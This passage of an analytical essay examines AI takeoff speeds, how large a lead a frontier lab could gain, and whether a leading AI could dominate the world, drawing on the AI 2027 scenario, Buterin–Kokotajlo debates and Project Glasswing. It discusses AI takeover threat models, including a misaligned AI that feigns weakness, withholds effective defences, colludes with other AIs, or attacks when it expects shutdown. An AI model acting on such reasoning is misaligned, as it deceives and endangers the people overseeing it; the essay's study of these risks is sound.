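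The most important methods may not leak through a product. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up might give others "a roadmap", which worried him for reasons of both safety and competition. A company that has learned to improve faster is therefore deliberately not sharing how, which Yudkowsky predicted and Hanson's third premise rules out.

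### Algorithms are easy to hide and easy to copy

How long such secrets last matters more now that progress depends heavily on algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions.

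*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives some of his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 therefore came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Most Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than many outsiders had assumed.

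A small group with better training methods could take the lead without having the largest data centre. Satellite images can show outsiders a data centre but not a training method. However, an engineer who changes jobs can take the method with her, and her new employer may need only weeks to try it. A lead in algorithms is therefore probably easier to gain than a lead in computing power, and easier to lose unless the leader finds new methods faster than the old ones leak.

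A follower that copies the leader's method may still gain much less from it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A university that learned the technique would gain 10%, while a rival with large data centres would gain nearly as much as the leader did. Davidson thinks such algorithms probably wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion by much, but they do mean that sharing methods openly most helps the followers with the most computing power.

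AI also speeds up copying. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published research. In 2024 the systems succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had reached the top of the scale. They start with the original code and data, which makes the task much easier than working out a rival's secret method from its finished product. But once a method is public, AI lets society adopt it with much less labour. Hanson's third premise depends on the copying rate keeping up with the leader's growth, and AI raises both.

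For now, they seem roughly balanced. The strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were about level on Epoch's index in November 2026, and the Chinese followers were months behind. Hanson would expect such small gaps. But the followers have had steady access to the leaders' products and publications, and about half of their closeness may depend on it. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a leader improves quickly and stops selling its products.

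### Whether the next explosion must be social

Evans and colleagues expect growth to stay broad for a different reason. They see large language models as the latest stage in how humans accumulate shared knowledge, because the models learn from what billions of people have written. They suggest that the same person may direct a dozen agents in the morning and share one agent with a hundred colleagues in the afternoon. An agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part and merge their answers. Intelligence would then grow "like a city", with no single mind in charge.

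Their historical argument, that earlier jumps in intelligence did not come from better brains, is weaker than it looks. Their first example is that primates' intelligence grew with the size of their social groups. But the research they cite for this, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, found that primates living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. Social life may have been the reason intelligence grew, but it grew through changes to individual brains.

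The later examples are more clearly social, but those inventions, unlike AI, had to spread in order to work. Nobody can benefit from a private language, and writing is far more useful when other people can read. A better way to train an AI works just as well if only one company has it, and makes that company more money. Even if every past explosion was social, a handful of examples are too few to show that the next one must be.

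The more useful part of their argument is about what a society would need to stay plural. They doubt that the usual way of aligning a model, having people rate its answers, can work for billions of agents. They compare it to a parent correcting a child, and would rely on defined roles instead. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills the roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI could check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check the government's risk assessments. Without AIs in these roles, they say, a financial regulator would have to police AI traders with business graduates using spreadsheets.

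In that last example, a regulator whose AI is a few months behind the traders' can probably catch most of what they do, but one whose AI is several factors of ten behind is in the same position as a regulator using spreadsheets. Institutions of this kind can help keep power divided as long as spillover keeps the parties' capabilities close. To create that closeness, a government would have to take a further step, such as requiring companies to give its auditors their best models.

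Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are sceptical of the whole contest. They compare general AI, as its prophets describe it, to the alkahest, the alchemists' universal solvent, because it is supposed to dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress. They expect imperfect technology to collide with imperfect institutions instead, and they think nobody can predict the result.

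Evans and colleagues are right that a discovery must pass through hospitals, courts and markets before it changes most people's lives. But this slows down a society's use of shared improvements as well as a leader's use of private ones, and a company that uses AI mainly to build better AI has few institutions to wait for. Evans and colleagues also describe language models as producing text that loosely approximates reasoning, but this was out of date when they wrote it, since such models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. If the consequences really are impossible to predict, that undermines Evans and colleagues' confidence as much as Yudkowsky's.

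Institutions have the most power over a leader when it can't improve without them. Anthropic can keep a training method secret, but neither it nor any other AI company can make its own advanced chips. Chipmakers, and the governments that decide who may buy the chips, could slow a leader down or supply its rivals, at least until the leader's AI learned to do their work too.

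## How the speed of takeoff changes the size of a lead

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, said that how much a head start matters depends on how AI grows. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between their owners stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader's power increases relative to everyone else's. He thought the worst case was a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplied computing power by 100, because whoever made it could immediately use it to find the other improvements first.

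The arithmetic is simple if the follower is on the same path as the leader but six months behind. The follower is then always where the leader was six months ago, so

leader's ability / follower's ability = the factor by which the leader grew in the past six months

If one party is six months ahead of another and both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their abilities stays constant, because each party's ability multiplies by the same factor every six months. Genewein and colleagues expect useful computing to grow tenfold a year. If ability grew at that rate, the leader would remain √10, or about 3.2, times as capable as the follower. If both grew 100-fold a year, the ratio would stay at 10.

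### Growth that speeds up

Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with ability itself. In the simplest case, ability grows in proportion to its own square, which gives

ability = C / (T − t)

where t is the present date, C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The follower has six months longer to go, so

ratio = (time left + six months) / time left

If AI does the research and improves the way computer chips did, λ + φ is 1.4 and the research equation gives a steeper curve. The ratio above is then raised to the power 2.5.

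| Leader's time left before T | Ratio, simplest case | Ratio with λ + φ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2 | 5.7 |
| 1 month | 7 | 130 |
| Half a month | 13 | 610 |

The leader is six months ahead in every row. Its lead grows as a ratio only because it gets more done in six months than it used to. Five years before T, the leader in the simplest case is growing by only about 20% a year, so being six months ahead gives it a 10% advantage, which nobody would think important.

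No real process reaches T. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so starting a year before T, the first doubling takes six months and the twentieth takes 30 seconds. Training a model or building a chip factory takes longer than that. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow growth long before T and bend the curve into an S, but they say nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

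When growth levels off, the follower catches up. Suppose capability follows an S-curve that starts by growing tenfold a year, and the follower is six months behind. The leader is 3.2 times as capable as the follower early on, 2.1 times as capable when it is halfway to the ceiling, and 1.2 times as capable a year later. The gap also closes after a sudden leap if the follower makes the same leap six months later, so Buterin's worst case depends on what the leader does in those six months.

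The lead therefore matters most when it is long compared with the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff multiplies ability a millionfold at a steady rate. If it lasts five years, a six-month lead makes the leader about 4 times as capable as the follower. If it lasts one year, the same lead makes it 1,000 times as capable. If it lasts six months or less, the leader finishes by the time the follower starts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise expected a fast takeoff to involve only one project at a time and a slow one to involve several.

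Real followers don't follow exactly the same path as the leader. Copying helps them catch up, and a leader that spends its profits on more computers can pull away.

### Would a rival be close behind?

Yudkowsky debated this in late 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the exchange. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. Even that AI would be worth a great deal, so companies would already be competing to improve it, and none would be likely to find an enormous gain that the others had missed.

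He turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expected it to complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky expected a missing ingredient to matter more than steady improvement. He argued that the Wright brothers didn't succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed aeroplane, and that the first atomic bomb wasn't an improvement on a slightly worse one built the year before. He also argued that the steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to people each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

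Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large ability that had gone unused. He argued that AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and should therefore leave fewer such gains undiscovered. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected people for building nuclear power stations either, and that people could build them because their intelligence was general. He partly accepted that deliberate selection for generality might produce a different curve of progress.

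Christiano made the stronger case in this exchange, but historical examples can't settle the question. Chess programs improved gradually over decades, while AlphaGo was a sudden improvement on earlier Go programs.

Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that progress can be smooth on a graph and still have sudden effects. Suppose an AI's IQ tripled every year. Somebody might publish a minor paper the year it went from 5 to 15, but society would change completely the year it went from 66 to 200.

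OpenAI has since published data that look rather like this. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI had been setting its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it switched to one with a loss of about 0.76, and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

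But a sudden new ability doesn't necessarily leave rivals far behind. About two months after OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was solving open problems in theoretical physics. So far Christiano has been right that the leading companies would stay close.

But rivals would be less safe than Christiano's prediction about the economy seems to suggest. Suppose output follows the simplest hyperbolic formula. The doubling that takes four years begins eight years before T and ends four years before it. The first doubling within a single year begins two years before T, so Christiano would win his bet with two years to spare. Yet the leader's output would grow from 1.06 times that of a follower six months behind, at the start of the four-year doubling, to 7 times a month before T. Gradual growth would still give followers and governments years of warning.

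Yudkowsky doubted that even the warning would be clear. Regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy, so its progress would not appear in output figures. A deceptive AI might also pretend to be weaker than it was until no one could stop it.

### How big and how fast

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI's labour roughly equals people's, total research effort must start growing at something like AI's pace.

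The change would seem abrupt even if AI's contribution to research grew at a steady rate. Suppose AI does 1% of the world's research and its contribution grows tenfold a year, while people's grows by 5%. Total research effort rises by 14% in the first year, nearly doubles in the second, and grows more than fivefold in the third.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by squeezing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In their version, the United States starts the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and drops the first atomic bomb three months later. A rival six months behind would not yet have started its own project when the bomb fell.

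They don't expect every field to accelerate equally. Mathematics and computer science could move very quickly, but drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for experiments. A leader could therefore be decades ahead in software and only a little ahead in medicine.

In 2025, Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made a narrower estimate of what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI software. They thought there was about a 60% chance that this would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. If a normal year of progress multiplies effective computing by 10, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of at least 32 at three times the normal pace, and 100,000 at ten times. A system with 32 times as much effective computing is not necessarily 32 times as good at anything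 people care about.

Critics doubt that the process would last long enough. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, and that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. One possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether AI companies can replace it with research labour. Under one method the two were good substitutes, and under another they were hardly substitutes at all. If the second result is right, a software explosion would stall soon after it began. The degree to which labour can replace computing power is the most important number in these forecasts, and it is still very uncertain.

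Many forecasts of a fast takeoff extrapolate METR's chart of the longest tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam challenges these forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have now published on how AI performs in their own staff's work, which is messier than a benchmark. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

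These data cover only four months, but they come from the kind of company where a takeoff would begin. They are hard to reconcile with forecasts that AI will soon do years of independent research. They are consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, because that finding rests on benchmarks, and a laboratory can double its lead in test scores without doubling its lead in practical research.

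### Could one country outgrow the rest?

The same arithmetic applies to economies. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson argued that a country with a lead in AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone.

Suppose two economies share no ideas and both grow hyperbolically, and one starts out 20% larger, with 55% of their combined output. When the larger economy has grown tenfold, it is three times as large as the other and has 75% of the combined output. When it has grown a hundredfold, it is 21 times as large and has 95%. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, its share would have stayed at 55%.

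This result depends mostly on the assumption that the two countries share no ideas. If each country's growth depended on the whole world's knowledge, both could speed up together and their shares of world output need not change. Britain industrialised first, but even at its nineteenth-century peak it produced only about a tenth of the world's output, partly because other countries copied its machines and partly because it had a small share of the world's population. Software could be easier to keep secret than steam engines sold abroad. But a country that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would also need enormous numbers of factories and power stations, and other countries might refuse to sell it the materials.

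### Where the laboratories are now

Public models give the leader only a small lead in time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point margin was worth

5 / 14 of a year = about 4.3 months

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's release on 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2's, and Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. OpenAI could not have built a model in eight days, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been close to finished when Fable 5.2 came out. Most of the four-month lead therefore came from comparing Fable 5.2 with an older OpenAI model.

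Fable 5.2 also came first on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but a different company came second there. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index.

The gaps look even smaller on Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, the best scores were 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. By the Elo formula used in chess, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61%.

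Epoch's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months is a better guide to a takeoff than Stanford HAI's conclusion that the gap has effectively closed. People can like two models' answers about holiday plans equally even if only one model can do original research.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model can be compared unusually directly with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI let Microsoft test it on the same code that OpenAI uses to measure pretraining loss. Mowshowitz reports that its loss was 0.819, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the White House told OpenAI in June not to release GPT-5.6 yet, so the model was ready by late that month. Microsoft published its score in November, which suggests that it was up to about five months behind in pretraining.

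### What the recent acceleration does to these gaps

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

When progress is faster, a given gap in loss represents less time, and a given delay produces a larger gap. Microsoft's model has a loss about 0.06 higher than the OpenAI model that began producing the mathematical results. That gap was two years and eight months of progress at the old pace, but is four and a half months at the new one. A company that stays six months behind OpenAI used to have a loss about 0.01 higher, and would now have one about 0.08 higher. Nobody knows how much ability a reduction of 0.08 will add, but the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also about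 0.08.

Whether the acceleration will last matters for rivals. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. gw (2026) gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. Such a backlog can be cleared only once, and a rival could catch up when the pace fell again.

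Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the gains from later training, which made o3 much more capable than GPT-4o, so a company could have a worse pretraining loss and still have the better model.

OpenAI thinks a much larger change is possible. Pachocki writes that as soon as 2027, AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining like the one it produced in mathematics. If one company made those advances a few months before the others, the result would be close to Buterin's worst case.

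Anthropic's acceleration might also be a single jump. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index became about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. OpenAI pulled ahead after its acceleration, and Anthropic caught up after its own. If the same training methods caused both accelerations, AI's help with research may explain less of Anthropic's than METR believes.

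Epoch AI also found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

In dprkay's Shortform (2026), another LessWrong user shows that METR's data fit a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Rivals could make the same jump themselves, but the faster progress would keep increasing the ratio as long as they stayed the same number of months behind. METR had evidence that outsiders haven't seen and may be right that AI did most of the work, but the public data are too sparse to show how much of the acceleration was a jump.

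### What public models can't show

Companies also have better models than the ones they release. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's data included three internal Anthropic models better than any the public had seen. OpenAI's loss figures include an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A tie between public models can hide a large private lead. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model a month ago and the other finished five months ago. The second company is four months ahead. With growth of ten times a year, a four-month lead is a factor of about 2.2, and with growth of 100 times a year, it is about 4.6.

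Delays of that length do happen. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of "a several-month model lead". That lead was in public products, but a company that keeps using an unreleased model for its own research can stay ahead in building the next one.

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would also slow its own research. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either promise.

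If ability grows tenfold a year, a six-week delay leaves a company behind by a factor of about 1.3. On the simplest hyperbolic curve, the same delay would leave it with only half the ability it would otherwise have had six weeks before T. A leader therefore loses least by pausing early in a takeoff, when it is also hardest to persuade anyone that a takeoff has begun.

METR's staff could not measure Anthropic's lead even with eleven weeks inside the company. They could see how fast Anthropic's private models were improving, but not how good OpenAI's or Google's were at the time. To measure the lead, someone would have to give every company's unreleased models the same tests at about the same time, and repeat them often, because six-month-old results are of little use now that six months matters more in the race.

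## Whether being smarter is enough to prevail

Even if a company could measure its lead, it still wouldn't know whether the lead was large enough to defeat everyone else. Bostrom called a lead that large a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate the rest of the world if it chose to. Greater ability gives a party this advantage only if the party can find moves that others can't foresee, it has the money, machines and helpers to carry them out, and the others fail to prepare a defence in time.

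If each condition is 80% likely once the earlier ones hold, all three hold only about half the time. But a patient leader can consider many plans and wait until one meets all three conditions, so this estimate understates the risk to everyone else.

### When both sides have AI

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In the worse of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, and wrongly believes its AI shares human goals. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control of the world, covers much of the land with factories, and in mid-2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

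Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes the scenario's ending rather than its dates, though he expects slower progress. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, although medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he reasons, the second strongest should be able to install air filters and sensors in buildings.

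He estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests with immediate results could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, they could cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Someone with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 people when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be about enough to stop it.

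The factor of 18 assumes that people use these measures everywhere. If a tenth of infections happen in places without them, Amdahl's law gives an overall factor of only 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/18), or about 6.7, and measles would keep spreading. Buterin admits that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks an incomplete defence can still work, because an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, and a good chance of failure might deter it from attacking.

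How well this works depends on what the AI expects to get if it doesn't attack. Suppose it would get a share s of what it wants by leaving people alone, all of it if an attack succeeded, and none if the attack failed. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than s. An AI sure of getting 90% of what it wants by leaving people alone would have to be more than 90% confident that an attack would succeed. One that expects its owners to shut it down next month has almost nothing to lose, so even a poor chance would be worth taking.

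Buterin is also more optimistic than most experts about computer security. If only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding software flaws, the attacker will find plenty, but if everyone has such tools, developers can run them before releasing a program, leaving few flaws for attackers to find. He added that if 100 million superintelligent copies of an AI couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

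AI has already beaten champion debaters at persuasion. To defend against this, he wanted everybody to have a loyal AI that checks what they read and hear. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with a slightly less superintelligent adviser. An app in Taiwan already checks messages on the user's own phone for rumours and suspicious links. If the crisis came within a single election cycle, it might be enough to give loyal AIs to politicians, civil servants and a few people in key companies.

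An adviser weaker than the persuader can still help when checking a claim is easier than inventing it. For example, it could catch a false statistic, but it would have more trouble with an argument built from facts selected to mislead.

Buterin's defences rest on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
- Consensus-1 can't hack everyone else's defences and disable them at once.
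- Consensus-1 doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thought the first could go either way, depending on whether governments bought all their security systems from one company or used a mixture of local and open-source technology. His arguments about software and persuasion are meant to show that the other two are not the lost causes pessimists tend to consider them.

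These arguments led him to favour an unusual mix of policies. He wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, because defenders need time. But he also wanted AI to spread widely, since defence is hopeless only if one party gets very far ahead. He thought it was dangerous to help one well-meaning laboratory win the race, because if its AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be able to resist it.

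### Whose AI would defend people?

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Vitalik's essay with his own objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he expected no such AI to exist. In his scenario, OpenBrain's AIs use their lead to absorb competitors through mergers or drive them out of business with better products, so the AIs that people ask to design their defences come from the same company as the attacker. DeepCent's AIs might be strong enough to compete, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders would have no reason to trust their advice.

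Tom Davidson thought an AI that held back useful defences might give itself away. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising ideas, ask human experts for another 50, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a very good one. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could easily list the ten best ways for OpenAI to limit its own power, and that OpenAI probably isn't doing any of them, yet this hasn't convinced the public that it is acting in bad faith. An AI could likewise put a lot of visible effort into defences and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

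OpenBrain's staff can retrain their AI, but the public can't retrain OpenAI, which weakens the comparison. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expected its leaders to trust the AI and worry about China instead.

The researcher Abram Demski doubted that having more companies would help much, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might all go wrong in the same way. If five companies each had a 50% chance of building a trustworthy AI, and those chances were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. If the companies all succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 50%, the same as with one company. Adding defenders, like adding voters, helps less when they share the same errors.

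Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't side with people instead. Any one of them could inform on the others in return for a reward, and people can back their promises with courts and contracts, while AIs planning to break the law have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but thought people probably wouldn't offer enough. At some level of AI ability, people also couldn't tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought no deal could hold, because people couldn't enforce it once the AI no longer needed them.

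Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind would lose, because growth in his scenario is so fast that a six-month lag means a huge gap in ability. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader throughout the intelligence explosion, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

Davidson replied that it takes years to build factories and equipment on a large scale, so a defender six months behind might still be in time. If each side starts to prepare as soon as its AI is good enough, the defence is ready first when

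defender's lag + time to build the defence < time to prepare the attack

If the lag is six months and a defence takes two years to build, people are safe from an attack that takes three years to prepare but not from one that takes one year. A cyberattack might take only days, so the defences against it must already exist. Davidson's reply also doesn't help if the stronger AI thinks of a plan that the weaker one never considered, because people would then build the wrong defence, even if they finished it on time.

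Kokotajlo distinguished between surviving a surprise attack and winning the war that follows. He said France might protect its power grid from every hacker and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. But he accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario, and he shared Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI. He wanted countries to govern the most powerful AIs together. He argued that protecting everyone in advance isn't always feasible, which is why societies catch murderers instead of giving everybody body armour.

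Buterin is right that being the smartest isn't enough for Consensus-1 to win. It also needs every other capable AI to be absent, compromised or on its side. Kokotajlo predicts that competition between companies and countries will bring this about, but they could still prove him wrong. So far, Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models have stayed closer together than he feared. However, his condition concerned the period of fastest growth and counts only companies with trustworthy AIs.

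Yudkowsky doubted, on more practical grounds, that defensive AI would always stay ahead of harmful AI. He asked where the AI was that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built it beforehand. Somebody has to decide to build a defence, pay for it and persuade people to use it before the danger is obvious.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to do this for computer security. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company decided not to sell the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before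 attackers had a similar model. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Outside evaluations agreed that the model was a real advance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on simulated attacks and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up from earlier models. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

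Defenders had much less time than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models similar to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. But in August the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anybody with enough computers could run a model that came close to Mythos on at least one important test.

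The gap was wider on other tests. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai's own figures show that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks, while Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 78%. Still, head starts are generally getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best downloadable models of mid-2026 trailed the leading private ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

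The defenders used their time mainly to find flaws. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Repairs were much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports about 9,300 patches, or 7% of the roughly 135,000 flaws the partners and Anthropic had found by October. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the real totals are probably much higher.

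Progress on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, looks even slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes security researcher Patrick Garrity's analysis of Anthropic's public records. By early November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings, and maintainers had publicly fixed 217 (0.6%). People had not yet checked most of the findings, so a fairer figure is 4%, the share fixed if we count only the 5,276 findings that Garrity considered real and distinct. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

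These figures support Buterin's view of where computer security is heading more than his optimism about getting there. Defenders with the better AI found flaws first, and some partners now run the model on new code before they release it. But AI shortened only part of the time needed to build a defence, as defined in the inequality above. Anthropic said its "human capacity to validate these findings" held it up. People could remove this bottleneck by installing the AI's repairs without checking them, but they would then be trusting it with their most important systems, and Kokotajlo's question about whose side the AI is on would matter much more.

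The head start also depended on the leader's goodwill, since Anthropic could have kept the model to itself. Even after the company invited about 150 more organisations in June, only around 200 had access, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such tools. Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have them too, which is Buterin's case for wide access. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any offensive tasks when the security firm Irregular tested it, so its release helped attackers as well.

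### Small forces and large empires

Kokotajlo used historical conquests as cases in which the leader had no goodwill. His talk, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, criticised a simple model of conquest in which an attacker needs more power than all its opponents combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean that controlled much of its trade.

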